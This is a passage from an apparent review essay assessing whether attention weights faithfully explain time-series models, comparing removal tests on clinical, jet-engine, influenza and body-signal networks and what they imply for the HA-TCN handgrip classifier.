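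The scoring has to account for receptive fields. Suppose the ripple covers steps 250 to 324, so that it can affect second-layer positions 250 to 471. If the network attends to the 75 positions from 324 to 398, the frequency count highlights the ripple almost exactly. If it attends to positions 250 to 324, the highlight falls on steps 177 to 250 and misses nearly all of the ripple, even though every attended position has part of the ripple in its receptive field. The test should therefore also measure how much attention the 222 affected positions receive. With equal weights they would receive 30 per cent, and the tanh limits their share to at most 76 per cent.

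A second network should learn the opposite task, with the slow release as the evidence and the ripple as the decoy. If the highlight moved from the hold to the release between the two tasks, this would be good evidence that HA-TCN's attention can track the evidence the network uses. If it stayed on the release in both, we could learn very little from the published maps about how HA-TCN diagnoses myotonia. Even a good result would apply only to networks trained on planted patterns, so the original network would still need the test with swapped releases.

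## What tests on clinical and other time-series models have found

Researchers have run removal tests on attention in several other time-series networks, mostly in 2026, and their conclusions conflict. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that attention "when leveraged properly" is an efficient and faithful way to interpret predictions. *Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a study of jet engines, advises engineers to treat raw attention weights only as a visualisation. Both conclusions could be right, because the studies tested different kinds of attention in different networks.

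Many of these networks are transformers, in which it is less clear what "the attention" is. HA-TCN has one row of weights per layer, but a transformer has several heads in each layer, each with a matrix of weights. Schwenke and Atzmueller (2023), in *Extracting Interpretable Local and Global Representations from Attention on Time Series*, describe the difficulties for single-channel signals. Some heads can be removed without any loss of accuracy, and later layers attend to vectors that already mix many time steps. There is also no agreed way to combine the matrices, so a researcher has to choose whether to use only the last layer, multiply the layers together, or weight each head by its gradient.

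### Hospital records and gradient-weighted attention

Fan and colleagues predicted death, length of stay, and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous complication of diabetes) from diagnosis codes and laboratory results in MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital patients. For each task they trained a recurrent network called StageNet, StageNet with an added attention layer, and a transformer.

They then explained about 1,000 randomly chosen samples with six methods, plus a random ranking as a control. Each method's score was its comprehensiveness multiplied by one minus its sufficiency. For example, if removing the top-ranked inputs lowers the predicted probability by 0.30 and keeping only those inputs lowers it by 0.10, the score is 0.30 × (1 − 0.10) = 0.27.

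Gradient-weighted attention needs a network with attention, so it applied to only six of the nine combinations of network and task. It beat integrated gradients in four of the six, every other method in at least five, and the random ranking in all six. Four wins out of six is weak evidence that it is better than integrated gradients, since a fair coin gives at least four heads in six tosses 34 per cent of the time, and the count does not show how large the wins were. It is safer to conclude that the two methods did about equally well.

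DeepLIFT, which passes differences in activation back through the network layer by layer, did worse than the random ranking in three of its nine combinations, all in networks with attention. Outperforming DeepLIFT in those three is therefore weak evidence that a method works well.

Gradient-weighted attention has a clearer advantage in speed. It ran about 15 times faster than integrated gradients, which needed 50 gradient calculations for each sample. By the study's figures, explaining all 137,778 mortality samples would take roughly three hours with gradient-weighted attention and over 40 with integrated gradients. The difference hardly matters for a small network and 737 handgrip recordings.

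The results also depend on what the networks learned. The transformer was only 24 per cent accurate on length of stay, against 58 or 59 per cent for the other two networks, and Fan and colleagues suspect that this explains why gradient-weighted attention did worse on that task. Ketoacidosis is so rare that the networks were over 99 per cent accurate with F1 scores of only 0.06 to 0.17. Most of the explanations for that task must therefore explain correct "no" answers, for which the data may contain little specific evidence.

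Raw attention weights were not among the six methods. The study therefore supports multiplying attention by its gradient, which brings in the class scores that the weights leave out, but not plotting the weights alone, as Lin and colleagues did. The study is still broader than much of the earlier work. Fan and colleagues criticise previous clinical benchmarks, including Meng and colleagues' 2022 benchmark on the same database, for covering too few tasks and types of network.

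### Raw attention in intensive care

In *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models*, Yeo, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared a network's attention weights with other methods on the same network. They used 48-hour records of intensive-care patients, with up to 135 variables, from MIMIC-IV and its predecessor MIMIC-III. The networks predicted death in hospital, readmission within 30 days, and a stay of more than seven days.

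To remove a reading, they replaced it with the patient's reading of the same variable that was nearest in time. The table shows the average change in the prediction as they removed more of the top-ranked readings, so higher is better. The figures are averages over both databases and all three tasks. HyMaTE combines a transformer with another kind of sequence layer, and STraTS is a transformer that uses the measured values directly instead of sorting them into bins.

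| Method | Transformer | Same transformer, pretrained | HyMaTE | STraTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TI-SAE (their own method) | 0.086 | 0.076 | 0.097 | 0.016 |
| Two-step rescaling of gradients | 0.063 | 0.054 | 0.062 | 0.071 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.060 | 0.051 | 0.049 | 0.067 |
| Attention | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.051 | 0.016 |
| WinIT | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.032 | 0.032 |
| Dynamask | 0.019 | 0.032 | 0.012 | 0.034 |
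| TimeSHAP | 0.009 | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.029 |
| Random ranking | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.007 |

Attention beat the random ranking in every network, so the weights do contain information about what the predictions depend on. Averaged over the four networks, its score was 0.035, compared with 0.057 for integrated gradients. It was better than WinIT, Dynamask and TimeSHAP, which work by removing or masking inputs, in two networks and worse than at least two of them in the other two. (TI-SAE has an advantage in this comparison, because its selection step trains partly on how far the prediction moves when the selected patterns are dropped.)

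The first two columns are the most informative because the architecture is the same in both. Pretraining the transformer to forecast its own inputs cut attention's score by almost two thirds, from 0.053 to 0.019, but barely changed the score for integrated gradients. How useful attention weights are as a guide therefore depends on how a network was trained as well as on its design. A good result for one HA-TCN might not apply to another that a hospital had pretrained on its own recordings.

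Averages over tasks can also hide cases where attention does well. For the plain transformer predicting death from MIMIC-III data, attention scored 0.100, integrated gradients 0.086 and two-step rescaling 0.088. When Yeo and colleagues applied the same network to newer patients from MIMIC-IV, attention still scored 0.097, while the two gradient methods fell to about 0.045. The network was just as accurate on the new patients. This is only one network and one task, but it rules out the claim that raw attention always scores lower than gradient methods.

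Yeo and colleagues also checked whether each method picked out readings that doctors would consider severe, based on SOFA, a standard scale of organ failure. They measured this with AUROC, the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen severe reading above a non-severe one. Attention scored between 0.54 and 0.57, compared with 0.50 for random rankings. Integrated gradients did little better, at 0.55 to 0.60.

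A low score here does not necessarily count against attention. About 86 per cent of the patients survived, and a network may have predicted survival from normal readings, which a faithful map would highlight. The results for WinIT show that a plausible map may not be faithful. On STraTS, WinIT agreed with the severity scale better than any other method, at 0.62, but removing the readings it ranked highest changed the prediction less than half as much as removing those ranked highest by integrated gradients.

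The replacement method suits sparse clinical measurements but not grip force. In a handgrip recording, the nearest reading is one time step away and almost identical, so replacing scattered readings with their neighbors would barely change the signal.

### Jet engines and the missing sensor

Nguyen and colleagues worked with C-MAPSS, a set of simulated jet-engine recordings from NASA. Their networks predicted how many operating cycles an engine had left from several sensors' readings over the last 30 cycles. For 40 test engines, they took the 20 per cent of cells (each one sensor's reading in one cycle) ranked highest in each map and set them to zero. They also did the reverse, keeping only the top 20 per cent and setting the rest to zero.

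| Map | Network | Change after deleting the top 20% (cycles) | Remaining error with only the top 20% restored (cycles) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | LSTM | 35.8 | 11.7 |
| Occlusion | LSTM | 35.3 | 10.7 |
| Last-layer attention | Transformer | 12.6 | 39.1 |

Attention seems far worse, but the comparison has two flaws. The methods ran on different networks, so a transformer that spreads its evidence more widely would produce a smaller change under any map. *EEG-Xplain* (2026) shows how much the network can matter. It reports how well several methods ranked stretches of brain recordings by their effect on each network's confidence. Occlusion had a rank correlation of 0.69 in one network and −0.70 in another, and integrated gradients ranged from 0.06 to 0.80. (Some of this variation is probably noise, because three of the networks divided each recording into only five stretches.)

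The other flaw is that the attention map covers only time. Nguyen and colleagues copied each cycle's weight to all the sensors, so deleting the top 20 per cent of cells removed six whole cycles and left the other 24. Integrated gradients gives each sensor its own score in each cycle, so with ten sensors, the same 20 per cent could be the two most important sensors in all 30 cycles. Engine wear is gradual, so the 24 remaining cycles probably still show most of the trend, and even a perfect ranking of cycles might have scored poorly.

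A fairer test would add up the integrated gradients of all the sensors in each cycle and delete the six highest cycles, using the transformer for both maps. It should also delete six random cycles as a control, because without one we cannot tell whether 12.6 is better than chance. Handgrip recordings have only one sensor, so the second flaw would not arise there. The study is good evidence that attention over time cannot identify a faulty sensor, but weak evidence about whether it finds the right times.

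Its results on stability are more useful. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to the standardised readings and recalculated every map. All three methods gave almost the same ranking as before, with correlations of 0.98. This agrees with Won's finding that attention can be highly reproducible without tracking importance. Retraining changed the maps much more. Between two LSTMs with different random seeds, the correlation was 0.63 for integrated gradients and 0.56 for occlusion. The researchers did not report this figure for attention.

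### Forecasts that get worse without the attended inputs

Two studies of forecasting more strongly support attention as an explanation. In *CVTA*, Joshi and Hauskrecht (2026) built a network that predicts an intensive-care patient's next measurement from each variable's latest value, its recent slope, and the time since it was last measured. The network assigns attention weights to variables, not time steps. For each forecast on the 37-variable Physionet dataset, they set the three largest weights to zero and renormalised the rest.

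Removing the three largest attention weights raised the mean squared error by 0.0417, about 18 times the network's normal error of 0.0023. Removing the three smallest instead changed the error by about 0.00001. The effect of removing the largest three varied widely between the variables being forecast. The error rose from 0.0015 to 0.1996 for oxygen saturation, but only from 0.064 to 0.076 for troponin I, a marker of heart damage.

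Removing the variables with the smallest weights was almost certain to have little effect, because dropping a weight near zero barely changes a weighted average. Removing three random variables would have been a more demanding control. The large effect of removing the variables with the largest weights is more informative, but renormalising the remaining weights may exaggerate it. In one lactate forecast, the top three variables held half the attention, so removing them would double all the other weights. That could give the network an average unlike any it had seen in training.

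Joshi and Hauskrecht calculate these weights from the identity of the variables and the timing of the measurements, not from the measured values. Two patients with the same measurement times would therefore get the same weights, even if one had normal bicarbonate and the other had dangerously low bicarbonate. A doctor can learn from the weights that bicarbonate matters for forecasting lactate, but not that a particular patient's result was alarming.

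Hashemi, Hooshmand and Razzaghi (2026) tested attention over time in *Modalities Should Talk to Each Other*. Their network uses 36 weeks of case data and accompanying health text to forecast influenza-like illness for the next 12 weeks. The network has attention in two directions, and they masked three weeks at a time in each direction.

| Attention | Top three weeks | Three random weeks | Bottom three weeks |
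|---|---|---|---|
| Text informing the numbers | 1.444 | 0.167 | 0.003 |
| Numbers informing the text | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.017 |

The table shows how much masking raised the mean squared error, which normally averaged 1.12 over ten training runs. Masking the most attended weeks of text more than doubled the error, raising it almost nine times as much as masking random weeks did. In the other direction, masking the most attended weeks raised the error less than twice as much as masking random ones. The effect sizes (Cohen's *d*) were 0.41 and 0.24, which are modest because the rise in error varied greatly between forecasts. The order of the three columns stayed the same when the researchers masked anywhere from one to 12 weeks.

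Hashemi and colleagues point out that the most attended weeks of text were overwhelmingly the most recent, which is a serious complication. Recent information helps almost any forecast, so masking the last three weeks would probably make the forecasts much worse even if attention played no part in choosing them. The right control would be to mask those weeks regardless of their attention weights. A similar control for HA-TCN would compare its highlight with a fixed red band at the usual time of the release. If masking the fixed choice did as much harm as masking the attended one, we would have learned little from the weights beyond the layout of the recording.

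### Heartbeats, brain waves and gestures

Grip recordings are most like other continuous signals from the body. In *A Self-Explainable Model of Long Time Series*, Wang, Cheng and Suo (2025) tested a classifier called EXCAP on brain recordings (EEG) of epilepsy, heart recordings (ECG) of irregular rhythms, and recordings of arm gestures, as well as the Wafer sensor recordings from chip manufacturing.

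EXCAP first uses the attention weights of a separate LSTM to divide the signal into segments. It places a boundary wherever the weights change sharply and uses the segments with high average attention as the explanation. A TCN then encodes each segment separately. To test the explanation, Wang and colleagues set the highest-ranked 15 per cent of the input to zero and measured how far the classifier's AUROC fell.

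| Data | EXCAP | Best other method | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy (EEG) | 0.380 | 0.038 | 0.019 |
| Heart rhythms (ECG) | 0.226 | 0.082 | 0.042 |
| Gestures | 0.092 | 0.035 | 0.002 |
| Wafer | 0.133 | 0.165 | 0.028 |

(The size of the EEG effect is uncertain. A fall of 0.380 from the starting AUROC of 0.99 is 38 per cent, but the paper gives 63.5 per cent.)

On all three kinds of body signal, removing EXCAP's segments affected the classifier more than removing the time steps other methods chose. Some of this advantage probably comes from removing continuous blocks. Methods such as integrated gradients score each time step separately and may choose scattered ones, whose removal does less damage to a smooth trace. Random blocks would therefore have been a fairer control than random points.

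Zeroing has the same problem here as in a handgrip recording, since the classifier may treat the flat stretch that replaces a seizure as calm brain activity.

The attention also comes from a different network than the one that makes the decision. The weights seem to mark informative parts of the signal, as the LSTM's weights did when Wiegreffe and Pinter gave them to a simpler text classifier. But the test did not include a ranking by the raw weights, so it cannot show whether attention explains the network that computed it.

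Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *IECG*, train a transformer on heart recordings to attend where a cardiologist would look. They turn textbook criteria into target maps for the network's attention. For example, one sign of first-degree heart block, a conduction fault, is a delay of over 200 milliseconds between two parts of the heartbeat, so the target map for that diagnosis covers the delay. In atrial fibrillation, the small P wave that normally starts each beat is missing, so their program marks where it should have been. Training penalizes the network when its attention differs from the target.

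After training on more than 800,000 recordings, the attention located abnormal regions with an AUROC of 0.756, which could help a cardiologist find the relevant part of a long trace. But because the penalty trained the attention to agree with clinical rules, that agreement is no longer independent evidence that the network found the right cue. Applying the same penalty to HA-TCN would make it highlight the release in nearly every recording, so a doctor would learn less from the highlight. Only removing the highlighted part and checking whether the diagnosis changes could show whether the network used it.

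This map also does not depend on the diagnosis. A hospital can add a classifier on top of the finished network without changing its attention, so the same heartbeat gets the same map whether the classifier returns "atrial fibrillation" or "normal".

Averaging can also remove time from the map. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) averages the raw attention of two EEG networks over time, heads and recordings, leaving one value for each electrode. Such a map may show which areas of the scalp the network attends to in general, but not which second of a patient's recording mattered.

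### Why the studies seem to disagree

The table sorts the removal tests by the kind of attention and by what the researchers compared it with.

| Data | Attention tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | Weight times gradient | Other methods and random | About level with integrated gradients |
| Intensive-care predictions | Raw weights | Other methods and random | Above random, usually below gradients |
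| Jet engines | Raw weights over time | Other methods on another network | Far behind |
| Intensive-care forecasts | Raw weights over variables | Least attended variables | Very large effect |
| Influenza forecasts | Raw weights over weeks | Random and least attended weeks | Large effect for text, small for numbers |
| Body signals and wafers | Segments from another network's attention | Other methods and random points | Usually the largest effect |

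Much of the disagreement comes from comparing raw attention with different baselines. Raw attention did better than a random or bottom ranking wherever researchers included one. It usually did worse than integrated gradients, though Yeo and colleagues found exceptions. These results are consistent with raw attention being a rough guide to importance, as Serrano and Smith found in text classifiers. Researchers will tend to call it faithful if they compare it only with random or low-ranked inputs, and weak if they compare it with gradients.

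Attention probably did well on hospital records because the researchers multiplied the weights by their gradients. The same correction has worked outside time series. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, found that the two best methods on deletion tests were gradient-weighted attention and Grad-CAM, which weights a network's activations by their gradients. Which of the two ranked first depended on what replaced the deleted parts of the image, so a small difference between good methods is weak evidence that one is better.

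The effect of removing attention weights also depends on the network's encoder. Removing raw weights had the largest effect in Joshi and Hauskrecht's forecaster, where each vector that attention averages describes a single variable. Removing a weight therefore removes most of what the network can learn from that variable, apart from a last value that it adds directly to the forecast. In a transformer or an LSTM, other positions may contain the same information, so the prediction can stay much the same. HA-TCN falls between these cases because its receptive fields overlap.

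The tests also differ because Joshi and Hauskrecht changed the weights, while Yeo and colleagues and the jet-engine researchers changed the readings. Good results from changing weights would therefore not necessarily apply to the shaded readings on a handgrip curve.

None of these studies tested HA-TCN's combination of raw, capped attention weights over a convolutional encoder with a single input channel. The closest evidence suggests that its weights would rank positions better than chance but less well than weight times gradient. This is uncertain because pretraining greatly changed the result for an otherwise identical transformer.
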